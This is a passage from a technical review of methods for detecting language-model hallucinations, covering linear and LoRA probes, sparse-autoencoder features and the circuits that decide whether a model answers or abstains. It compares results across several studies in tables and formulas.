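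Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers grouped the questions. Accuracy has little room to improve on questions the model usually gets right, and greedy decoding starts from a very low accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong. But picking the most common answer wouldn't help with the second group, so the probe must use something other than how often an answer appears.

Orgad and colleagues' probe scores each answer after the model has written it, so their results show that the model's hidden states differ between right and wrong finished answers. This is slightly weaker than their conclusion that a model may encode the right answer internally and still write a wrong one. The results don't show that the right answer was already present in the hidden states while the model was writing a wrong one. The researchers present the experiment as a diagnostic, not as a way to reduce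 errors.

The probes carried over poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a score based on the lowest logit in the exact answer, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills: probes transferred among three sets of factual questions and among three sets that test common-sense reasoning.

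Even these results come from tests that favoured the probes. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse direction between datasets, and they chose the layer and token that worked best on each test set. A developer without labelled examples from the new task could do neither. The researchers conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, and that developers should be cautious about using a trained detector on new kinds of task.

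### Flagging invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that runs while the model writes long answers. It detects false entities, such as names, dates, figures and citations, rather than false claims, because an entity has a definite first and last token. A claim may not be clear until the end of a sentence, and extracting it usually means rewording it, which breaks the link to particular tokens.

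To get training text, the researchers wrote more than 20,000 prompts and added them to an existing set of 2,280. The new prompts covered specialised topics, biographies, research questions that ask for references, and well-known American court cases. Each model answered a sample of the prompts at low temperature, with each answer limited to 2,048 tokens.

Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each answer word for word, searched the web for evidence on each one, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be correct in context, so a real person in the wrong role should fail. A program discarded any extracted text that didn't appear in the original answer, because Claude sometimes invented passages.

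The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. The annotation caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The researchers counted "Insufficient Information" as a hallucination, so a true but obscure detail that can't be found online gets the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn which details are hard to verify.

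### Linear probes and LoRA probes

The simpler detector is a linear probe on a layer about 95% of the way through the model. For each token $i$, it estimates the probability $p_i$ that the token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens.

Training has to deal with the fact that an error may affect only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but all the tokens have the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

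$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\!\left(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\right)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty used in logistic regression. The label $y$ is 1 for a false entity and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers every token $i$, and the second covers every labelled entity $s$. Suppose "born in 2002" is a false entity and the probe gives its three parts scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The first sum penalises each low score by 2.30, although "born in" is harmless. The second uses only the highest score and adds 0.11. If the entity is true, the second sum pushes all its tokens towards low scores. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside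 any entity.

The second detector adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's original weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices to each one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in all the layers before the probe and trained them together with it. The adapters can change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, while a linear probe alone can use only what the hidden states already contain in a simple form.

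Adding LoRA adapters also changes what the model writes. The main LoRA results come from lightly restrained adapters, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU exam from 70.9% to 67.4%. A judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 34.4% of the time. Another version penalised any difference between the two models' token probabilities. Its MMLU score was 71.2%, the judge preferred its answers 52.8% of the time, and the detector's AUROC on long answers fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe, which leaves the model's output unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.854.

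### Results on long answers, short answers and maths

Obeso and colleagues compared both probes with three measures of uncertainty on two Llama models. LongFact is the existing set of prompts for long factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the probes had not trained on. These are the AUROCs:

| Test and model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
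|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
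| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Maths, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe beat every uncertainty measure on long answers by at least nine points. For three other models, the researchers report only the probe results. On LongFact, the linear and LoRA probes scored 0.820 and 0.873 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.838 and 0.895 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.848 and 0.889 for Mistral Small 24B. Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

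The comparison on long answers probably exaggerates the probes' advantage over semantic entropy. To adapt that method, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. A sentence that begins "She also" can continue truthfully in many ways, so the continuations may differ even if the model knows the facts. The original method for biographies avoided part of this problem by asking specific questions about each claim. Unlike the uncertainty measures, the probes were also trained on labels from the same annotation process as the long-answer test labels, so they could learn patterns specific to that process.

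Neither concern applies in the same way to trivia and maths, where the labels come from answer keys. The trivia test is still easy, because it includes only questions that the model got right or wrong all five times and leaves out those it answers correctly only some of the time. On this test, plain token entropy beat the linear probe for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The maths result is more surprising, because the probes were trained on factual entities and a maths solution contains almost none. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and they may also belong to harder problems. But the linear probe still beat perplexity and token entropy, which had the same advantage. The probe did slightly worse than semantic entropy on the smaller model and better on the larger one.

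Probes trained on long answers transferred to short ones better than the reverse. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia when both were tested on trivia. When tested on long answers, a probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers, regardless of how many trivia questions were in its training set. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but those labels don't seem to replace labels for long answers.

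An AUROC of about 0.9 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false ones in Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers. If an answer had 100 entities and 30 were false, the probe would catch about 22 of the false ones, miss about eight and wrongly flag seven true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. The method may also miss sentences that connect real entities in a false way, although the annotation sometimes labels a whole phrase in those cases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

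### What a probe detects in another model's text

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of the five models and tested it on text written by the other four. The model with the probe read the other model's finished answer as input, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe on Mistral Small 24B also did almost as well when trained on answers by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own answers.

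When Llama reads an answer written by Mistral, the probe has no access to the hidden states Mistral computed while writing it. Most of the information the probe uses must therefore be available to another model that reads the text, so the probe can't depend mainly on a signal of ignorance found only in the writer's hidden states.

There are at least three possible explanations. The reading model may know the correct fact and so detect the error. Both models may lack the fact, since they learn from similar text, which contains little about obscure subjects. Or invented details may have a recognisable style, such as a very precise figure or a citation in a standard format. Under the second explanation, the probe detects the reading model's ignorance, which happens to match the writing model's.

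Two other patterns suggest that the reading model's knowledge matters. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, and every probe did better on text by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model can't verify some of the correct details that a large one writes. But the larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage. The researchers ran this test only with LoRA probes, which retrain the reading model to find errors, so a linear probe might depend more on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

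The result is useful whatever the explanation. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of a closed commercial model, but they could run its answers through an open model with a probe. This would check the answers against the open model's knowledge, so if that model is weaker, the probe could flag facts that the closed model has learned.

### Training without human labels, and the cost of running a probe

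Web-search labels are expensive, and they come from a model that makes mistakes. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024) introduced MIND, which trains a detector without human labels. The detector is a small neural network that takes as input the hidden states the language model computes as it generates text, so it can run in real time. A program automatically creates the training labels, called pseudo-labels. One general way to make such labels is to cut a reliable text off just before a name, let the model continue, and check whether it writes the same name. The paper reports that MIND beat existing detectors. It also introduced HELM, a benchmark of text and hidden states from six language models.

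Automatic labels tie the detector to the kind of text they come from. *OpenHalDet* found MIND's labelling too closely tied to its original setting to use across many kinds of task, so it retrained the classifier on ordinary right-or-wrong labels. That version joins the final-layer hidden state of the last token to the average over the whole answer, and feeds the result to a network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Because it needs labels and reads the answer only once it is complete, its scores don't test the two properties that set MIND apart.

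Running any of these classifiers takes very little computation. Obeso and colleagues call the extra computation negligible but give no figure per token. A linear probe does the same small calculation as one that runs before the answer, but for every token. A network of the size that *OpenHalDet* uses, with 8,192 inputs, needs about 2.1 million multiplications, under 0.03% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate one token. The version of semantic entropy for long answers needs far more computation. The median entity in one of the test sets was five tokens long, and each continuation could be up to twice the entity's length, so ten continuations could require up to 100 tokens for an entity of that length, and their meanings must then be compared.

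Most of the effort in building a token-level probe goes into the training data. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 annotated answers for their main probes, though 2,000 long answers per model were enough for the three additional models. They released the data, and because of the transfer between models, a developer with a new model may not have to start from scratch.

### Long chains of reasoning

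A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its final answer, so an early warning could save much more computation than it would on a short factual question. The maths results suggest that a probe can detect a failing solution from the text of the working. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) examines whether a model's hidden states become more informative when the model asks a question about its unfinished solution.

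Luo and colleagues had a "student" model pause partway through a maths problem and write a question for a "teacher", which was usually the same model. Before the teacher replied, a probe predicted how often the student would reach the right final answer. The probe was a small neural network that took two hidden states from the student's final layer, one from just before the question and one from just after it. To get the training targets, they let the student finish each solution five times and counted the successes. They trained the probe on only 130 problems and tested the system with three Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B.

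The two hidden states together predicted success better than either one alone, so writing the question seems to add some information about whether the solution is going well, even without outside facts. The Brier scores for the Qwen3 models ranged from 0.157 for the smallest to 0.121 for the largest. These are much better than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get, but they are hard to interpret without the success rate. On problems that a model solves 86% of the time, a constant guess of 0.86 would also score 0.12.

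At each pause, the student wrote several possible questions, and the probe scored each one. The final answer was also right less often when these scores differed widely. The spread of the scores was only weakly related to how much the questions differed in wording, and in Olmo almost unrelated, so the probe was not simply measuring the variety of the questions.

Luo and colleagues used the scores to decide when to intervene. If the lowest predicted success rate at a pause was 0.6 or less, the teacher answered the highest-scoring question and the student rewrote the step. In the most selective version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps first picked out the weak ones. Of the solutions this version flagged, 51% had been wrong without intervention. With pauses at fixed intervals and no grading model, the figure was 30%, so much of the selectivity may come from the grading model rather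 than the probe.

Finding the failing solutions did little to fix them. In the most selective version, accuracy rose by 19.3 points on the 28 flagged cases where the student had been consistently wrong, but fell by 13.8 points on the 135 where it had been consistently right. The average gain over all flagged cases was 0.22 points. The teacher's replies may partly explain this. A simple text search of 472 replies on competition maths found that about 25% confirmed the student's work and under 6% corrected it.

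## The case for locating the components that decide to answer or abstain

A probe may learn to recognise the format of a question instead of the model's ignorance, as some semantic entropy probes probably did with yes-or-no questions. Interpretability researchers propose a stricter test. They look for a component that responds when the model lacks knowledge, change its activity, and check whether the model switches between answering and declining. If the model switches, the component affects the decision, which is a reason to trust its activity as a signal on new kinds of question. A developer who understands how the decision goes wrong might also be able to correct it inside the model.

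### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

The single numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ from a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Its training needs no labels and penalises both the error in the sum and the number of activations $a_j$ above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one represents by reading texts in which it is active.

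Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used existing sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find features that worked across all four kinds of name, they took each feature's lowest score among the four and chose the features for which it was highest.

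The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect refusals. They steered the models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly every question. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals about unknown names, and in one case the model invented facts about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and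 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so steering shows that the feature can cause refusals but not that it normally does. Better evidence of its normal role is that refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training reused an existing ability to recognise names.

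The features also affect factual recall. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some retrieve facts from the last token of a name. Those heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name even when it was known.

To build a detector, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a different feature, one that separates right from wrong answers when the model doesn't decline. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, the best such feature had an AUROC of 0.732, measured just before the answer began. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The AUROC is only moderate, but it comes from the activation of a single feature with a plausible meaning.

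### A default refusal, and how it misfires

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how recognition leads to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each layer of the model has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes one token at a time. The researchers replaced the MLPs with a substitute network of 30 million features and mapped which features activate or suppress others. They then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

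When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of him. The map shows a group of "can't answer" features that activate whenever the prompt is formatted as a chat, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

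Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Haiku declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the project. A detector that relied on name recognition could miss the Karpathy error,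 because it would treat the same features that allowed Haiku to answer as signs of knowledge.

The evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts to one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku decline, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

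### Measuring the decision at the first token

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision more systematically, in ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. From the models' responses to a separate set of unanswerable questions, they collected 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the gap between the highest logit in each group:

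$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

Here $c^*$ is the answering token with the highest logit and $a^*$ is the abstaining token with the highest logit. If the margin is positive, the model's most likely first token starts an answer. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full response.

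Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Those from KUQ were questions that nobody can answer definitively, such as ones about future events. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue questions require combining information from several documents, one of which may be missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913) across 30 model-dataset combinations. But the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models tended to answer them. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and describe it as a failure of control, because the model's hidden state contained information that should have led it to abstain.

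The opposite mistake, favouring abstention on an answerable question, was just as common. Averaged over the published results, the margin was negative, meaning it favoured abstention, on 29% of the answerable questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, the margin favoured answering on only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions but favoured abstention on 74% of the answerable ones. Weak abstention can therefore explain only about half of the wrong decisions.

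### Splitting the margin into components

The margin can be split up because each attention head and MLP adds a vector to the hidden state, and the logits depend on the total. If $\mathbf{c}_k(x)$ is the vector that component $k$ adds at the last token, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector that converts the final hidden state into the logit for token $t$, then

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (\mathbf{u}_{c^*} - \mathbf{u}_{a^*}) \cdot \mathbf{c}_k(x)$$

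The term $\kappa$ contains the contributions that don't come from any head or MLP. A positive $v_k$ pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. The split relies on the standard approximation that the final rescaling of the hidden state is fixed.

These contributions show what each component adds directly, but components also affect one another. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested many together. They first picked 72 to 87 candidates per model, those whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. Each candidate got a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. With the model's weights fixed, they adjusted the gates to minimise

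$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}(2y-1)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in a batch and $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one. This raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. Starting from the resulting gates, they ran the procedure twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. A component that matters resists one of the two pressures:

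| Where the component's contribution is larger | Under pressure to open | Under pressure to close | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | Open | Stays open | Commitment-promoting |
| Unanswerable questions | Stays closed | Closed | Abstention-promoting |
| About the same on both | Open | Closed | Irrelevant |

They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that got the same label at least eight times. This circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. It had 16 components in Gemma 3 12B and 64 in Phi-4. Summing only the circuit's contributions gave the correct sign of the margin on 88% of test questions.

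The labels are easy to misread because they record whether a component's contribution is larger on answerable or unanswerable questions, not which way the component pushes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds about 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The procedure labels it abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards answering on both kinds of question.

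### Early answers and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the margin across layers. On unanswerable questions, contributions towards answering built up until about 80% of the way through the network, whether or not the model eventually abstained. The running total then dropped sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through when it answered. Commitment-promoting components also tended to come earlier, outnumbering abstention-promoting ones in the first 60% of the layers in every model. The researchers conclude that the push towards answering builds up early and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

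They tested this by scaling the components' outputs. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin (unsupported answers) from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions with a negative margin (false abstentions) from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect, reducing false abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% but raising unsupported answers from 29.6% to 41.8%. This is good evidence that both groups affect the decision, though amplification mostly swaps one kind of error for the other.

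The results changed when the researchers amplified components 100 times or more. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstentions in most models, but unsupported answers stayed common when the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting ones. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention. But a component amplified a hundredfold outweighs almost everything else in the hidden state, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

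Removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of test questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what their label suggests. The labelling procedure may explain this. A component that contributes −1 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it pushes towards abstaining on both. These components clearly matter for telling the two kinds of question apart, because removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components from outside the circuit.

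Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped more questions towards answering (17.1%) than towards abstaining (7.8%), as the theory of a late, weak correction predicts. But that difference comes entirely from Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. In four of the ten models, more questions flipped towards abstaining than towards answering. The theory therefore fits some models much better than others.

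### The circuit as a detector

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge whether a question is answerable from the contributions of the circuit's 16 to 64 components, along with summary figures such as their average. It reads them at the end of the prompt. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. These are averages over the ten models, mostly calculated from the published scores:

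| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit classifier | Contributions of the circuit's components | 0.864 | 81.4% |
| HaMI, a trained neural network | Hidden states of the written answer | 0.838 | 79.2% |
| Margin alone, cutoff at zero | Two logits | 0.782 | 69.2% |
| Same kind of classifier on random components | Contributions from outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69.4% |
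| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.529 | 54.9% |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of ten sampled answers | 0.513 | 56.2% |

The margin's AUROC is lower than 0.811 here because this comparison uses only the test half. The comparison with random components is the strongest evidence for the circuit because it shows that the choice of components accounts for much of the gain. Logistic regression on the same contributions was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, so the network's complexity adds little. The two sampling methods do badly partly because they measure consistency, and ten samples that all answer "nobody knows" are perfectly consistent.

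The gain of 12.2 points in correct decisions overstates the circuit's value, because the margin's cutoff was fixed at zero while the researchers tuned the classifier's cutoff on labelled questions. In AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, the gain is 0.08. The comparison also omits an ordinary linear probe trained on the same answerable-or-not labels at the same token, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain over that simpler option.

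The classifier transferred fairly well to new datasets. Nguyen and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to HotpotQA, where misleading passages replace the ones needed, and SelfAware, which includes questions with no definitive answer. They tested the original ten models and two larger ones, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which they had located new circuits and trained new classifiers. The classifier beat the zero cutoff in all 24 tests and HaMI in 19. On average, it decided correctly 92% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 87% for the zero cutoff, and 76% of the time on SelfAware, compared with 67%.

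The main limit is that all of this concerns unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't address wrong answers to answerable ones. A question about an author's birth year is labeled answerable in such data even if the model never learned the date, so the classifier learns that answering it is the right decision. A high score therefore means that the question looks answerable, but the model may still get it wrong. The detector doesn't cover the most common case at a knowledge boundary, where people know a fact that the model hasn't learned.

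### Degrees of familiarity

Name recognition is closer to that case, because it depends on a particular model's training data. That data covers some subjects much more than others, but Ferrando and colleagues treated recognition as a choice between known and unknown. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether hidden states reflect degrees of familiarity. His dataset has 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, he trained a probe at the last token of a question such as "Who is ...?" to separate the most popular names from invented ones. He then checked whether the probe's scores also rose with popularity across all the real names.

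| Model family | Polish training | Correlation of score with page views | Refusals by the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0 of 1,600 |
| PLLuM | Further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0 of 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 | Part of multilingual training | 0.09 | 779 of 1,600 |
| Qwen3 | Part of multilingual training | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0 of 1,600 |

The best evidence that training creates this gradation comes from two PLLuM models, because Brzezinka could also test their base models. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The larger Qwen3 models did little better than the smallest, so size alone doesn't produce the effect.

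The probe doesn't seem to depend much on the language of the question. Brzezinka tested six Bielik and Gemma 4 models by changing "Kim jest ...?" to "Who is ...?" and keeping the names. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other. On names absent from training, the Bielik probes still kept 98% to 100%, but the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74% to 93%. This is a fairly easy test of transfer between languages, because the name makes up most of the question and stays the same.

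On the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.934. Some of this separation may come from spelling. A classifier given only short runs of letters from the names reached 0.786, even though Brzezinka had matched the invented names to the real ones in length.

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) could compare names with the training data because they used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text. They had another model invent names that sounded like those of real people, companies and products. In a sample, the typical real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the main part of The Pile, depending on the type of fact, and the typical invented name occurred at most twice. A linear probe at the last token of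 the name separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The best layers were just before the middle, as in the Gemma 2 work.

A model can have seen a name without knowing a particular fact about it, as the Karpathy example and Brzezinka's results show. Bielik 11B, one of the models Brzezinka tested, answered correctly 6% of the time about the least popular names and 68% about the most popular, and its familiarity score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.764. Semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.805, but required generating five answers. The AUROC for Qwen3 14B's familiarity score was much higher, at 0.914, but that figure is very uncertain because the model was mostly right about only seven of the 240 real names in the test.

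### Models that don't act on the signal

Three of the four model families in the Polish study never declined to answer, although their hidden states separated real from invented names. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar gap in Pythia. A model that doesn't recognise a cyclist could still truthfully complete "was born in" with "a region in his country", but Pythia strongly favoured naming a specific place, even for invented people. Pythia models have had no chat training to make them cautious, so this result is better evidence of what pretraining leaves out than of how finished products behave.

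Gemma 4 12B was the only model in the Polish study that declined to answer, and it did so inconsistently. It refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies that affects refusals in addition to the model's familiarity with the subject.

Brzezinka also showed that a familiarity direction can control Gemma's refusals. He took the average difference between hidden states for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones, and added it to layer 30 at every token of the answer. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and Gemma wrote fluent false biographies instead. These pushes were about 39%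 and 13% of the length of the hidden state, respectively, far smaller than those needed in the Gemma 2 work. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal and often ruined the text. However, he derived the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. Because he applied it throughout the answer, the experiment also doesn't show that Gemma's own refusals depend on familiarity at the end of the question.

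*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives another reason for caution about steering. Kazei put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3 1.7B, which declined 147 of them. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about that period named a year. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions about earlier topics wrong and declined none of them. A date in the question therefore seems to trigger its refusals much more than missing knowledge does.

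Kazei found three directions in Qwen's hidden states that could steer the model to start a refusal in place of most invented answers. They came from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature and direct optimisation, and they differed from one another by 50 to 81 degrees. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique direction that the model uses. Only about a third of the steered responses that began as refusals went on to decline, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening, without changing its hidden states, produced the same proportion of full refusals, so steering in Qwen mostly controlled how the response began.

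Nguyen and colleagues judged their interventions on the commit-abstain circuit by the margin at the first token. This margin closely matches the full response in an unmodified model, but Kazei's result suggests the match may not hold after an intervention changes the components.

Kazei also looked for a sparse autoencoder feature that marks invented answers in Qwen and found no concentrated one. Qwen seems to invent an answer by default when it lacks a fact, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse by default. A mechanism found in one model may not work the same way in another, so a developer would have to repeat the search and the interventions for each model.

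## Do the signals carry over from one task to another?

A developer who has built a detector on trivia questions may want to use it on business documents, in Hindi, or halfway through a conversation. Studies of whether this works seem to contradict each other, partly because they run different tests. Some train a new detector for each task, which shows whether the method is widely useful. Others train the detector once and apply it unchanged to a new task, which shows whether a developer can use it there without collecting new labels. A detector can also fail when the language changes or the conversation runs to several turns, even if the questions stay on the same subject.

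### Training a new detector for each task

*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its four main models are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each model gives one main answer per question and five more at temperature 1, and every detector scores the same main answer. GPT-4o-mini compares that answer with reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The researchers drop the abstentions and split each dataset separately into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Detectors that need training therefore always train on other questions from the dataset they are tested on.

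The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity and semantic entropy need no training, while SAPLMA and this version of MIND are small neural networks trained on hidden states from each dataset. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
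| Responses based on supplied text (RAGTruth) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summarisation | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Science problems | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
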